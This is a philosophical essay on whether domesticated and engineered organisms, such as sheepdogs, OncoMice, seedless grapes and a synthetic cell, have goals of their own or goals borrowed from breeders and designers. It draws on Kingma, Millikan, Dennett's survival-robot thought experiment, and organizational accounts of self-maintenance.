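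Functions of this kind come from people, because they depend on people's plans. But a basset's heart pumps blood whether or not anyone has a plan for it. An account based on use plans therefore explains what people want from a basset, but not most of the dog's own functions.

Brian Epstein raises a more general worry that theories of artifacts that build on Millikan's work force very different things into a single model. He grants, in Epstein (2012), *Review of Creations of the Mind, ed. Margolis and Laurence*, that these theories explain how makers, artifacts and functions fit together. His worry seems fair for forks, but it matters less for dogs, which have genes, parents and offspring, so selection applies to them literally.

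### One trait with two functions

Kingma proposes a single kind of function that covers both nectar and surplus milk. The alternative is that a bred trait can have two functions at once. Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, holds that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at the same time.

Sperber's seedless grapes show how closely biological and cultural functions can fit together. The grapes attract people who propagate the vine, so the grower and the vine both benefit. According to VitisGen3's *Seedlessness in grapes*, a wild grapevine can clone itself by growing roots where its stem touches the soil, and people have exploited this ability for thousands of years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Sperber's general point that domesticated organisms perform their cultural functions by performing their biological ones, and vice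 versa.

Sperber uses examples like this to question the idea of an artifact. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Creations of the Mind*, he regards chickens as no less artifactual than hammers or neckties, and he doubts that anyone can build a useful theoretical notion of an artifact on the usual examples. On his view, philosophers can call livestock artifacts, but the label doesn't establish that all of an animal's purposes are human ones, because a chicken can be thoroughly artifactual and still have biological functions.

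Millikan offers another way for a trait to have two functions. A trait has a direct proper function because of a history of selection and copying, as the heart does. It has a derived proper function when it is produced by something whose direct function is to produce things for a purpose. Her example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has shown before. The shade has no history of selection, so it has no direct function. But the mechanism that changes the animal's colour has the direct function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so the new brown has the derived function of camouflage.

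Human intentions work the same way on Millikan's view. An intention's direct function is to bring about what the person intends. If someone builds a can opener of a new design, opening cans is its derived function, even if it never opens one. An ordinary can opener gets this function both from its maker's intention and from the history of earlier can openers.

For breeding, this suggests that a new trait can start with a derived function and later gain a direct one. Suppose a shepherd crosses two collies, hoping for a dog that works further from the sheep, and one pup does so in a way no earlier dog did. The shepherd's intention could give this behaviour a derived function straight away. If breeders then favour the pup's descendants for it, the behaviour gains a direct function too. The same idea could help with the first working protocell, whose membrane would have a function from its designers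 even though it had no successful predecessors.

"Derived" means something different here than it does in "derived goal". Whether a derived function comes from someone else depends on where the producing mechanism is. The mechanism that produced the chameleon's brown is the animal's own, so the colour's derived function doesn't come from anyone else, whereas the can opener's function comes from somebody else's intention. If a collie meets an awkward flock and makes a turn that no dog has made before, the turn may get its function from the dog's inherited drives rather than from the shepherd's intentions at that moment.

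### A mouse that is supposed to be ill

In Sperber's grapes, what people want also helps the plant to spread. In the OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse engineered to develop tumours, the two seem to conflict. The tumour serves the researchers' purpose, but it reduces the mouse's chances of surviving and reproducing. On a view that gives the mouse's body both an engineered and a biological function, the body seems to perform the first by failing at the second.

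Kingma thinks this is more troubling than it first appears. Someone could throw a cat at an enemy without changing what the cat's parts are for, because that only uses the cat. A wholly designed organism is different, because its designers' purpose is a strong candidate for its proper function. She imagines a synthetic immune cell that lets a virus infect it and then destroys both itself and the virus. It would be odd to say that the cell malfunctions by doing what it is supposed to do.

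Kingma's solution is to count reproductive success more broadly. People decide which mice breed, and they continue only the lines that model cancer successfully. A tumour therefore contributes to an OncoMouse's inclusive fitness, as a soldier ant's death in battle can contribute to the ant's. Kingma concludes that the supposed conflict between engineering and biological functions disappears. Developing tumours is a function of the mouse on the selection account and, if reproductive success is counted this broadly, on the causal role account too.

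Sperber's view probably does not give a very different result. If people keep the strain going only because it develops tumours, its cultural and biological functions coincide, as they do in grapes. Neither view can explain what is wrong with the mouse as a failure of function.

This creates a problem for Boorse and others, who define disease at least partly as biological dysfunction. If tumours are functional in an OncoMouse, then by this definition the mouse doesn't have a disease, even though it was made to have one. Kingma considers three replies.

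One response is to define disease as a condition that is bad for the organism, rather than as dysfunction. Tumours are bad for mice, and breasts too heavy to carry are bad for chickens. Kingma resists this because animals do many things that harm them without being ill. Bees die after stinging, and male salmon die after spawning. She also asks whether the sheepdog is dysfunctional because it would be better off eating the sheep or lazing about. This example is weaker, since herding may be what a keen collie most wants to do. Kingma also notes a risk of circularity. If an animal's good consists in fulfilling its biological functions, then the chicken's enormous breast must be good for it.

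Another possible reply, which Kingma finds unconvincing, is that the OncoMouse isn't ill but only models a disease, much as a computer can model a traffic jam without being in one. This reply doesn't apply to dairy cows or chickens, which don't model anything. And if the same growth appeared in a mouse kept to model diabetes, everyone would call it a disease.

The reply that Kingma tentatively prefers relies on the flexibility of the causal role account. Boorse bases the standard of normal function on what is statistically typical for a group. Ovulating about once a month is normal for women between 15 and 45, but a girl of seven who doesn't ovulate has nothing wrong with her. The verdict depends on which group is chosen. A meat chicken that can barely walk is normal among meat chickens, but compared with all chickens it lacks the normal ability to support its own weight. The verdict also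 depends on which environment is assumed. Dairy cows and meat chickens do badly if they are expected to find their own food and avoid predators. Kingma suggests that people rely on such comparisons when they call these animals and the OncoMouse ill.

This is a plausible description of how people judge, but it doesn't explain why all mice are the right comparison group. Someone who compared OncoMice only with one another could call the rare mouse without a tumour defective. Kingma also concedes that the comparison may fail if the altered animals come to outnumber the rest, which is a real possibility for chickens, since farmers raise tens of billions of them for meat every year. Even then, few people would call a chicken that can't walk healthy. They probably choose the wider group because they can already see that the bird is badly off, which supports the first reply more than Kingma allows.

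### What a function shows about a goal

The case for calling a bred animal's goals borrowed relied on people's part in its history. Kingma's argument removes much of that support. If surplus milk and nectar have the same kind of function, then a function can't be borrowed merely because people did the selecting. A collie's herding would get its function from the history of collies, and shepherds would be part of that history as bees are part of the history of flowers.

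It doesn't follow that herding is the collie's own goal. Developing tumours may be a function of the OncoMouse, but the mouse isn't trying to develop them. A Holstein's milk may secure human protection without the cow aiming for it. In both cases selection favoured the trait for its effect on reproduction, and the animal need not want this effect or even benefit from it.

One could try to close the gap by assigning the goal to the lineage instead of the single animal, but a theory about the lineage's success doesn't identify the animal's own goals. Kingma raises a related question about laboratory mice. Laboratories may sell mice that never breed and use the money to keep the parental line going, and she wonders whether the relevant biological individual is each mouse or the whole line. The line does benefit from the tumours in evolutionary terms, but the single mouse is what looks for food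 and runs from a hand.

Drives are more closely connected to goals than milk or tumours are, because a drive works by making the animal pursue something. Hunger helped earlier animals survive by making them seek food, but a hungry dog wants food, not survival. The herding drive helped earlier collies reproduce because shepherds favoured dogs that pursued sheep in a useful way. Its function may therefore include securing the shepherd's care, but the dog pursues the sheep, and selection explains why it has a drive to do so.

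A function can also change while the goal stays the same. Suppose breeders keep a line of collies only for their coats and their company, and no longer care whether the dogs can work. As with the basset's ears, the stalking drive's usefulness with sheep would no longer keep it in the line, and the drive might acquire a new function or lose its old one. A pup from this line could still lower its head, fix its eyes on a flock and begin to stalk.

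## Dennett's view that all goals are derived, including ours

A collie's drive to stalk a flock is about the sheep, in the way that beliefs, maps and shopping lists are about things. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term that covers much more than intending to act.

A shopping list has derived intentionality, because the marks on it stand for milk only if people use them that way. The shopper's thought of milk doesn't seem to need anyone else's interpretation, so many philosophers call its intentionality original, or intrinsic. John Searle is the best-known defender of a sharp distinction between the two. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, summarizes Searle's view as holding that human intentionality is intrinsic, whereas a computer's is parasitic on its programmer's. The distinction also applies to goals, because a goal is about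 an outcome.

Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) uses a vending machine to show how derived intentionality works. The machine accepts US quarters, but it can't distinguish them from certain Panamanian coins that American mints struck from the same stock. In the United States, accepting a Panamanian coin is an error. If a Panamanian firm buys the machine to take the local coins, accepting a US quarter becomes the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Only its users' purposes determine which coins it is supposed to detect.

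Searle could agree with all of this. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett extends the argument to frogs, whose eyes trigger a flick of the tongue when a small dark shape moves past. He imagines zookeepers raising frogs for generations on flying food pellets, so that the frogs that detect pellets best leave the most young. At some point the descendants' eyes become pellet detectors instead of fly detectors, but Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask exactly when. He then uses a story about a robot to extend the argument to people.

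### A robot for a sleeping client

Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to spend four hundred years frozen in a capsule that needs power and protection. She could install the capsule at a carefully chosen site, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. Or she could put it inside a giant robot that can move out of danger. Dennett compares the first strategy to that of plants and the second to that of animals.

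The woman can't give orders while she sleeps, so the robot has to find energy and avoid threats by itself. It also has to deal with other robots, which carry other sleepers and compete for the same supplies. Some might be good allies and others parasites. Since its designers can't foresee all this, they give the robot one ultimate goal, keeping the sleeper safe until 2401, and the ability to work out further goals as circumstances change. Some of its projects may last a century, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. All its preferences descend from the ones its designers gave it, but the designers might be horrified by what it ends up wanting.

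Anyone who holds that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that the sleeper, who is the robot's client, is still the source of all its goals. Dennett calls this position client centrism. He then applies it to people, using the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. We relate to our genes, and to the selection that shaped us, roughly as the robot relates to its client. If the robot's origin makes its goals derived, then our origin makes our goals derived too.

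Dennett accepts that our goals are derived but denies that this makes them any less real. He recommends saying the same of the robot's goals, because the robot has become a centre of self-control by facing problems and more or less solving them. He uses "derived" to describe where a goal came from, so a derived goal can still be the system's own.

### A dog with two designers

On Dennett's view, all of a collie's goals are derived, because natural selection and the shepherds who bred it both count as its designers. Anyone who thinks only the herding is derived has to explain why breeding by shepherds makes a goal derived when natural selection does not.

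The distinction between a shepherd's purpose and purposeless natural selection doesn't work well for dogs, because people did some of the selecting without intending to change them. Dennett makes a similar point about artifacts. If the vending machine reached Panama by mistake, people there might come to rely on it without anyone deciding what it was for. He compares this with the unconscious selection that Darwin described in domestic animals.

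Suppose early shepherds fed the dogs they liked best, while later ones bred towards a written standard. If the breeder's purpose determines whose goal it is, the herding drive was the dogs' own in the first period and borrowed in the second. Yet the dogs might have stalked in the same way throughout, with the same things going on inside them, while only the shepherds' thinking changed.

In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad treats breeding as a special case of ordinary evolution, with breeders' tastes replacing those of predators. Like Kingma's comparison with bees, this doesn't show that having a plan for the result never matters.

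The vending machine is also a poor model for a dog. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that what counts as an error for the machine depends on what its present owners want, whereas natural selection concerns an animal's origins. For a dog, those origins include a breeder's choices. New owners can change what the machine is supposed to detect by moving it to Panama, but a family doesn't change a working collie's goals by buying it as a quiet pet.

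### Can selection explain an individual's traits?

Dennett's comparison works only if natural selection designs people in something like the way engineers design robots. Nanay doubts that it does. One of his objections draws on a dispute among philosophers of biology. They agree that selection can explain why a trait is common in a population, but disagree about whether it can explain why a particular animal has the trait.

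Elliott Sober argues that selection can't explain why an individual has the traits it has, because selection only eliminates individuals. Suppose an animal has two offspring, a female with a useful new mutation and a male without it. The male dies, and the female has a daughter who inherits the mutation. The daughter has the trait because it arose in her mother and passed to her. Her uncle's death is irrelevant, because she would have had it even if he had lived.

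Karen Neander grants that this is true of some kinds of selection. If one type of clay crystal grows faster than the others in a pool, it may take over, but the crystal stays the same. She argues that cumulative selection, where changes build up over generations, is different. When selection spreads an early improvement to more animals, later mutations have more chances to add to it. An animal today might therefore have a complex trait, such as an eye, partly because other animals were eliminated in the past.

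Nanay objects that Dennett's argument depends on a very controversial claim. He doesn't claim that Sober has won the debate, and has argued against him elsewhere. He also concedes that Dennett could do without an explanation of any one person's mind if selection explained why people in general have minds that are about things. That answers the worry about individuals, but Nanay thinks the claim that selection only eliminates is still a problem for Dennett.

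Sober's argument applies to a shepherd who drowns weak pups just as it does to a hard winter. But shepherds also choose which dogs mate, which helps determine which pups come into existence. Nanay mentions Mohan Matthen's argument that Sober's reasoning fails for sexual selection, in which animals choose their mates, although Tim Lewens has replied that the argument isn't conclusive. If Matthen is right, a breeder who pairs two dogs may explain more about a particular pup than a winter could. But the explanation would come from the pairing, and an unplanned mating between the same two dogs could produce the same pup.

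Nanay's other objection would stand even if Neander were right. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. He thinks that calling a computer's intentionality derived implies that the programmer's work is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do, not just part of the explanation. Similarly, a corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it, or others of its type, to open them.

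In biology, the selection happened to something else. Selection favoured ancestors' hearts for pumping, which tells us what a living person's heart is for only if it is a heart of the same type. Nanay argues that nobody can say what makes it the same type without assuming what needs explaining:

- Defining hearts by their function is circular, because the function is what the argument is supposed to explain.
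- Defining them by their form fails because fish and mammal hearts differ in structure, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Defining them by common ancestry puts an eagle's wing in the same type as an ancient amphibian's foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors might separate the two, but Nanay thinks we can't say how recent without asking what selection favoured the limb for, which brings function back in.

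He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not, but adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

The argument about types seems too strong, because it would also count against explaining the heart's function by past selection, and that explanation has nothing special to do with minds. A defender of such explanations could reply that we can trace the ancestry of the eagle's limb without first classifying it as a wing. We can then ask what has recently kept limbs in that line the way they are, and the answer is flight.

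If Nanay's objection succeeds, it also applies to the collie. A toolmaker designs a corkscrew directly, but a shepherd only chooses which of a pup's ancestors breed, so his choices affect the pup as indirectly as natural selection does. By Nanay's standard, the pup's herding would be no more derived than a person's thoughts.

### A designer without purposes

Jerry Fodor objects that selection has no purposes to pass on. In a passage that the writer Steven Poole quotes, Fodor says that traits can't literally be the ones Mother Nature had in mind, because there is no Mother Nature. He has nothing against metaphors in science, but thinks it must be possible to replace them with a literal account when necessary.

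In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett grants that selection has no foresight and only filters variants, which arise regardless of what an animal needs. But he thinks that human engineers differ from selection only in degree, and that no designer tracks good reasons perfectly. Some engineers are brilliant, and others adopt whatever solution occurs to them, with no guarantee that it is right.

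This counts against the idea that engineers have perfect foresight, but Fodor's objection doesn't depend on that idea. Even a dull engineer can think of the sleeping client and want her to survive, which natural selection can't do. Treating this as a difference of degree requires accepting Dennett's broader view that having a purpose means fitting a certain pattern, whether or not anything represents the purpose.

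Ruth Millikan, who explains functions by histories of selection, agrees with Dennett that natural selection produced the human mind. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she traces their disagreement to two ways of predicting what something will do. We take what Dennett calls the intentional stance when we predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. We take the design stance when we predict its behavior from what it was shaped to do, as when we expect a smoke alarm to sound when there is smoke.

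According to Millikan, Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance. On this view, we find out what a trait is for by interpreting natural selection as if we were reading a mind. If two interpretations fit equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right.

Millikan puts the design stance first. Suppose the ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper match the odd street layout around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the city only if we thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, an animal's sensible behaviour so far is a reason to expect more only if selection has shaped the animal to behave sensibly.

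Millikan also thinks we don't need to read nature's mind, because nature doesn't represent its purposes or do anything like reasoning. What selection favoured a trait for is a matter of history, even when we lack the evidence to find out. Sometimes the history gives no single answer, as with a peacock's tail that is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, but she thinks such problems are limited to particular cases.

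On her account, a history of selection can determine what a wolf's hunger is for, even if no mind had that purpose first. It is then hard to see whose goal the wolf's could be derived from. Selection would determine what a collie's herding is for in the same way, whatever shepherds wanted.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett writes that he was "initially dumfounded" by how many philosophers thought his argument too radical to take seriously. He replies that the biology is uncontroversial, since organisms' bodies come from a process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of their genes. But biologists can accept this without thinking that genes want anything. Dennett's reply defends the biology, whereas Fodor objected to calling the process a source of purposes.

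### Goals without a designer

Bennett thinks Dennett conflates two claims. He accepts that what an animal wants depends on how it relates to its surroundings, so that nobody could discover it by examining the animal alone. But he sees no reason to accept that its wants must come from the purposes of something else. He adds that people attributed wants to one another for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution.

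He imagines an animal that snaps at flies and occasionally at bits of bark blowing past. It might want flies and sometimes make mistakes, or it might just want small dark things. Dennett would ask what selection favoured the snapping for. Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways but passes up other chances to eat bark, it wants flies. One could study a collie similarly, by seeing whether it does whatever gathers a scattered flock or stalks the same way regardless of the result. Neither test requires knowing what a shepherd wanted.

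Dennett answers that one theorist may see a single goal where another sees a list of reflexes, and that we need some reason to expect the pattern of behavior to continue. Bennett agrees that evolution can supply that reason. But evidence that a dog will keep gathering sheep does not support the claim that its goal is derived.

If natural selection is a designer only metaphorically, Dennett has not shown that human goals are derived in Searle's sense. Searle's defenders can consistently say that people have original goals and the robot has none. But they still have to explain why being engineered would leave the robot without original goals if it plans, makes mistakes and protects itself in the same way people do.

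Dennett argues this point further in *Get Real* (1994) with Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was then building. He thought that if Cog could find a thorn in its finger, recognize it as bad and pull it out, its builders would care about the objection that it lacked intrinsic intentionality only if the lack would cause it to make mistakes. This gives engineers a good reason to ignore intrinsic intentionality, but it doesn't establish whether the thorn would be bad for Cog or only for the people who wanted Cog to work.

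Part of the survival robot's story doesn't depend on natural selection. Once another robot has talked it into a different mission, we can't explain what it does by the sleeper's interests alone. We also have to know what the robot is now trying to do. Dennett thinks plants are different, because treating them merely as survival machines explains everything they do. By that test, wheat and collies differ even though people bred both. A collie that slips out at night to chase a neighbour's sheep, and risks being shot, is serving neither its shepherd nor its genes, and the natural explanation is that it wants to chase sheep.

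## Goals belong to whatever keeps itself going

Some philosophers think an organism has goals of its own because it must keep acting in certain ways to go on existing. A collie has to eat, keep warm and heal its cuts, and if it stops doing these things it dies. A car can stand unused in a garage for ten years and still be a car, so on this view it has no goals of its own. An organism that people bred or built does have them, because it too must keep acting to survive.

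### From Kant's tree to Nicholson's machines

Immanuel Kant drew the contrast behind this view in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains that, for Kant, each part of an artifact is there because someone had an idea of the whole. A watchmaker shapes the spring and wheels to fit a plan for a watch. The watch's purpose is extrinsic, because the plan is in the watchmaker's mind.

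The parts of an organism depend on the whole too, but nobody assembles them. Kant thought the parts must instead produce and maintain one another. His example was a tree, which produces other trees, grows by turning what it absorbs into its own material, and has parts that keep each other alive. The trunk carries the leaves, and the leaves feed the trunk. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, and its purpose is intrinsic.

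Kant recommended studying organisms as if someone had designed them, without asserting that anyone had or concluding that trees really have purposes. He could make sense of parts that depend on a whole only by supposing that an idea of the whole had guided them, and he didn't think science could find such an idea in nature. Desmond and Huneman defend a version of this position in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*. They argue that biologists can't explain what organisms do without referring to goals, because rational beings can't help seeing organisms as having goals, but that goals aren't part of the world in the sense that mass is.

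Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who published *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966, was less cautious. He started from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which stays the same stone by keeping its matter, an animal stays alive by constantly replacing its own. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* uses as an epigraph a passage in which Jonas holds that purpose belongs first to this way of existing and only second to the structure of the body.

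Francisco Varela came to a similar view. Unlike Maturana, he later drew on Kant and Jonas to argue that living things have purposes. Sugar, for example, is only a molecule until there is a bacterium that needs it as food.

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that organisms serve themselves while machines serve others. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while an air conditioner's pump circulates coolant to keep the machine working for its owner's benefit. Somebody outside the machine also has to notice when the pump wears out and replace it, whereas the elephant repairs its own heart, to the extent that it can be repaired. Nicholson concludes that a machine as a whole has a function but an organism as a whole does not. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*,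 similarly hold that any agency a machine seems to have reflects that of its makers.

Nicholson deals with an obvious exception, farm animals, in a note. When people domesticate or genetically modify an organism, he writes, they hijack its activity so that it performs additional functions on their behalf. The organism keeps its own ends, and the human ends are added to them. McLaughlin seems to have thought the same about sheepdogs. According to Holt's *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems* (2020), McLaughlin treats them as having both an intrinsic and an extrinsic purpose.

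This is a reasonable description of a collie, but it leaves open whether the herding drive is an additional function that people imposed or has become one of the dog's own ends. To decide, we need to know what makes an end the organism's own.

### How self-maintenance sets a standard

Mossio and colleagues start their organizational account with things much simpler than dogs. If someone heats a thin layer of liquid from below, the molecules at first move at random. Above a certain temperature difference between the bottom and the top, they form a pattern of what physicists call Bénard cells, with billions of molecules circulating together in each cell. The molecules make up the cell, and the cell constrains which way each molecule turns. The cells last only while heat flows through the liquid and while the pattern and the molecules sustain each other.

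A system of this kind maintains itself, because its activity is one of the conditions of its own existence. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence organizational closure. The name is slightly misleading. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) stresses that an organism can have closure only if it stays open to energy and matter from outside. So a cow's need for hay, or for a person to bring it, doesn't count against the cow's closure.

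Closure is supposed to explain why something exists by what it does, as the heat of a candle flame keeps the combustion going. It also provides a standard of success, because the flame must stay hot enough to keep burning.

On the organizational account of Mossio and colleagues, a system's goals are the stable states in which it can exist, not simply the states it corrects towards. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees, but it would survive at 5 degrees. A dog would probably die if its body temperature fell to 20 degrees. The dog therefore has a stake in its own temperature that the thermostat doesn't have in the room's.

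One can still ask why ceasing to exist should count as failing. A flame will go out unless it stays hot, but it doesn't follow that it ought to stay hot. Holt argues that McLaughlin's version of the account depends on a value judgement, because it singles out persistence as the only good and the only goal. I think the same worry applies to the other versions.

Later versions of the account describe the circle in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an artery directs the flow of blood. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who in 2000 described a cycle in which constraints channel energy into work and the work rebuilds the constraints. An artery eventually wears, for example, but the blood it carries feeds the cells that repair it. Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio then used "closure" for a whole set of constraints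 that depend on one another in this way. Their definition is stricter than the one in the 2009 paper, where even a flame has closure.

A flame lacks differentiation. It contains many kinds of molecule but makes no distinct parts with different jobs, whereas a cell makes parts such as a membrane and DNA. The membrane keeps the right concentrations inside, and the DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. Neither the membrane nor the DNA would last long without the other.

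The requirement that the system produce its own parts also separates what is functional from what is merely useful. Oxygen helps keep a dog alive, but the dog doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful. The dog's lungs are functional because they help keep the dog alive and the dog grows and maintains them.

Not every function is essential. A person who goes blind can survive by finding other ways to eat and get about, which Mossio and colleagues describe as a shift to a different regime of self-maintenance. Some regimes include other people. The sound of a heartbeat does not directly help the body, but it may help a doctor find a problem and keep the patient alive. Mossio and colleagues call the sound's role in that setting a secondary function.

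Herding could have a secondary function too. If a shepherd feeds only the dogs that work, a collie's herding helps to keep the collie alive. If the dog moves to a family that feeds it whether or not it works, herding no longer has this function, though the dog may be as keen to herd as ever.

### A cell without a past

Sune Holm's thought experiment about Arto tests whether an organism's origin matters. Arto is a single cell that scientists have assembled from non-living materials. They haven't programmed it to do anything for them, but it can survive and reproduce in a dish. It has a membrane, a metabolism that supplies energy and material for growth, and a genome that controls the metabolism and allows the cell to copy itself. The membrane lets only some substances through, and the metabolism uses some of what comes in to maintain the membrane.

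Suppose damage stops the membrane from filtering. Arto can no longer repair itself, so it will die. Yet Arto has no naturally selected ancestors, so Gary Varner's theory implies that the damage does not frustrate any interest of Arto's. Holm finds this unacceptable, since the same damage would harm a yeast cell that works in the same way.

He proposes instead that a non-sentient organism has a biological interest in something if and only if that thing contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. By this definition, Arto and the yeast both have an interest in a working membrane, regardless of where they came from.

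This definition is practical because biologists can watch what keeps a cell going now, whereas it may be very hard to find out what selection favoured in its ancestors. The definition also does not imply that tumours are good for an OncoMouse just because scientists selected for them.

The main difficulty for this view is that flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves. A hurricane weakens over cold water, so by the same reasoning warm water seems to be in its interest. Holm considers requiring differentiation, which would exclude flames, but prefers to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests. He adds that these interests need not matter morally.

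This reply is consistent, but it makes "interest" a very thin notion. If a hurricane has an interest in warm water, having an interest may mean only having conditions under which one persists. Requiring differentiation would rule out hurricanes, as most people want, but someone would have to explain why a system with several cooperating parts can have a good when a system with one pattern can't. Mossio and colleagues introduced differentiation to explain which systems have parts with functions, not which systems have a good.

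Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, thinks Holm gave up the selection account too soon, because natural selection isn't the only kind of selection. Arto's makers chose a membrane that filters, and on Basl's view their choice gives the membrane that function, as a watchmaker's choice gives a spring its function. Arto then has an interest in a working membrane because of its history, and hurricanes have no interests because nothing selected their parts.

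Basl accepts that ordinary artifacts also have interests on this view, and that these are not derived from anyone else's. Like Millikan and Neander, he accepts that a chance creature such as the swamplion would have no biological functions. To make this seem less strange, he imagines throwing gears over his shoulder and having them land, by luck, arranged as a clock. He denies that the result is for telling the time. But he says that a dog that appeared by chance would have psychological interests like any other dog's, so it would still be bad to torture it.

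Holm's and Basl's accounts differ if Arto's makers, worried about it escaping, give it a membrane that dissolves after a week. On Basl's account, dissolving looks like one of the membrane's functions, because the makers chose the membrane partly for that reason. On Holm's account, dissolving is simply what kills Arto. Basl's account is better at explaining what the membrane is for, and Holm's at explaining what is good for the cell. Neither treats Arto's interest in staying alive as coming from its makers.

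### Dependence and outside control

Arto can look after itself in its dish, but many bred and engineered organisms can't manage without people. They may still be autonomous rather than heteronomous, because an organism can depend on something outside itself while its standards come from within.

Wild organisms often depend heavily on other organisms. Holt describes a mealybug, a small sap-sucking insect, with a bacterium living inside it and a second bacterium living inside the first. The outer bacterium starts making phenylalanine, an amino acid the insect needs to survive. The inner bacterium continues the process, the outer one takes it further, and the insect finishes it. Few people would conclude that the mealybug's efforts to feed are not its own.

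Holt uses cases like this to argue that organisms can have extrinsic purposes as well as intrinsic ones. She takes a trait's purpose to be intrinsic when the trait and the end it serves belong to the same self-maintaining system, that system has some control over the relation between them, and the end helps to maintain the system. The mealybug's bacteria contribute to a larger system as well as to themselves, so they also have extrinsic purposes. Holt calls this cooperative, and thinks it requires the bacteria's intrinsic purposes without diminishing them, because only something that already maintains itself can be a partner of this kind.

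Parasites can give their hosts a more harmful sort of extrinsic purpose. Certain barnacles grow inside a crab and push an egg mass out under its abdomen, where the crab's own eggs would be. The crab can no longer breed, but it grooms the barnacle's eggs, fans water over them and helps them disperse, so its care helps only the barnacle's lineage continue. Infected males do this too, and they develop a wider abdomen and smaller claws.

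Holt prefers to say that one animal can have traits that serve another's ends. She rejects the alternative, that the care is a trait of the barnacle, which happens to use the crab's body, because the same reasoning would make a pond part of the beaver that dammed it. She adds that serving another animal's ends in this way differs from having the extrinsic purpose of a tool, because the barnacle has no plan for the crab and didn't create it.

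Breeders, unlike barnacles, have plans, and in that respect they resemble toolmakers. But the crab shows that an outsider can change an animal's behaviour for the outsider's benefit while the animal still feeds and protects itself for its own sake. Heteronomy can therefore affect one trait without affecting the whole organism. The next three organisms depend on people in different ways.

Seedless watermelons need growers to produce every new generation, but each plant takes up water, builds leaves and seals its wounds itself. Mossio and colleagues hold that reproductive organs have no function for the individual that has them. They suggest that these organs function in a larger system, the line of organisms that continues over generations, though they admit that nobody has yet worked this theory out. For the watermelon, that system would have to include the growers, who decide whether to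 plant another crop and what counts as a good one. So there is a case for calling the line heteronomous. The individual plant is at most dependent on growers, and if it wilts, it fails to meet its own conditions of existence, whether or not anyone wants the fruit.

Many bulldogs can't deliver their puppies naturally, because breeders have favoured large heads and narrow hips. If labour stalls, the mother may die unless a vet operates. Like oxygen, the vet's help comes from outside but serves her survival. A broken-down car needs a mechanic too, but only its owner is worse off if none comes. The dog's need for surgery therefore shows that she depends on people. Her body's shape, however, suits people's taste and endangers her, much as a crab's body, altered by a parasitic barnacle, suits the barnacle. The breeders' standard explains the shape of the head and hips, but a stalled labour is bad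 for the dog because it threatens her survival.

Engineers have given bacteria the human gene for insulin. A bacterium has no blood sugar to regulate, so making insulin uses energy and material without helping to maintain the cell. Doctors and patients set the standard for good insulin. Insulin production is the clearest of the three examples of a heteronomous trait, although the cell's membrane and metabolism still help maintain the cell.

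The company keeps the cells warm and fed because they make insulin. A defender of the bacterium's autonomy could object that, if we count the factory as part of the system, the insulin helps to keep the cells alive, just as the sound of a heartbeat can help to keep a patient alive. Mossio and colleagues do allow that such verdicts depend on how one defines the system. But the company feeds the whole tank, so a cell that stopped making insulin would get the same sugar as its neighbours and use less energy. A cell's own insulin therefore makes almost no difference to its survival, whereas the collie that eats only when it works depends on herding to survive.

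### Whether self-maintenance is enough for a goal

All of this assumes that bacteria and watermelons can have goals. In their 2025 paper *Biological agency*, the theoretical biologist James DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne criticized a broad version of that idea, the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. They found no support for that claim in current biology.

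In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), DiFrisco elaborates that an organism's goal is just the aspect of fitness that its behaviour serves, and that natural selection explains why it behaves that way. He considers the claim that organisms devise their own goals untestable unless they can report their mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work he and Gawne had criticized, answers that she means a physical, testable capacity that involves no conscious desire. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that claims as bold as those DiFrisco and Gawne describe would need strong proof, but says that the target of their criticism is broad.

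The organizational account mostly avoids the objection that it is mysterious, because it explains self-maintenance by ordinary physical causes. It is more vulnerable to the objection that "agency" adds nothing, because a biologist can completely describe how a cell's membrane and metabolism keep each other going without calling this a goal.

Fulda, who does believe in biological agency, has a similar complaint. He thinks the organizational account shows how agents fit into the physical world but misses what is special about them. When a cheetah chases a gazelle, it turns whichever way the gazelle turns. Each turn is explained by the fact that it was necessary for catching the gazelle, and one could know everything about how the cheetah's organs maintain one another without having given that explanation. Fulda proposes using the pattern of behaviour to identify agents and closure to explain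 how they are put together.

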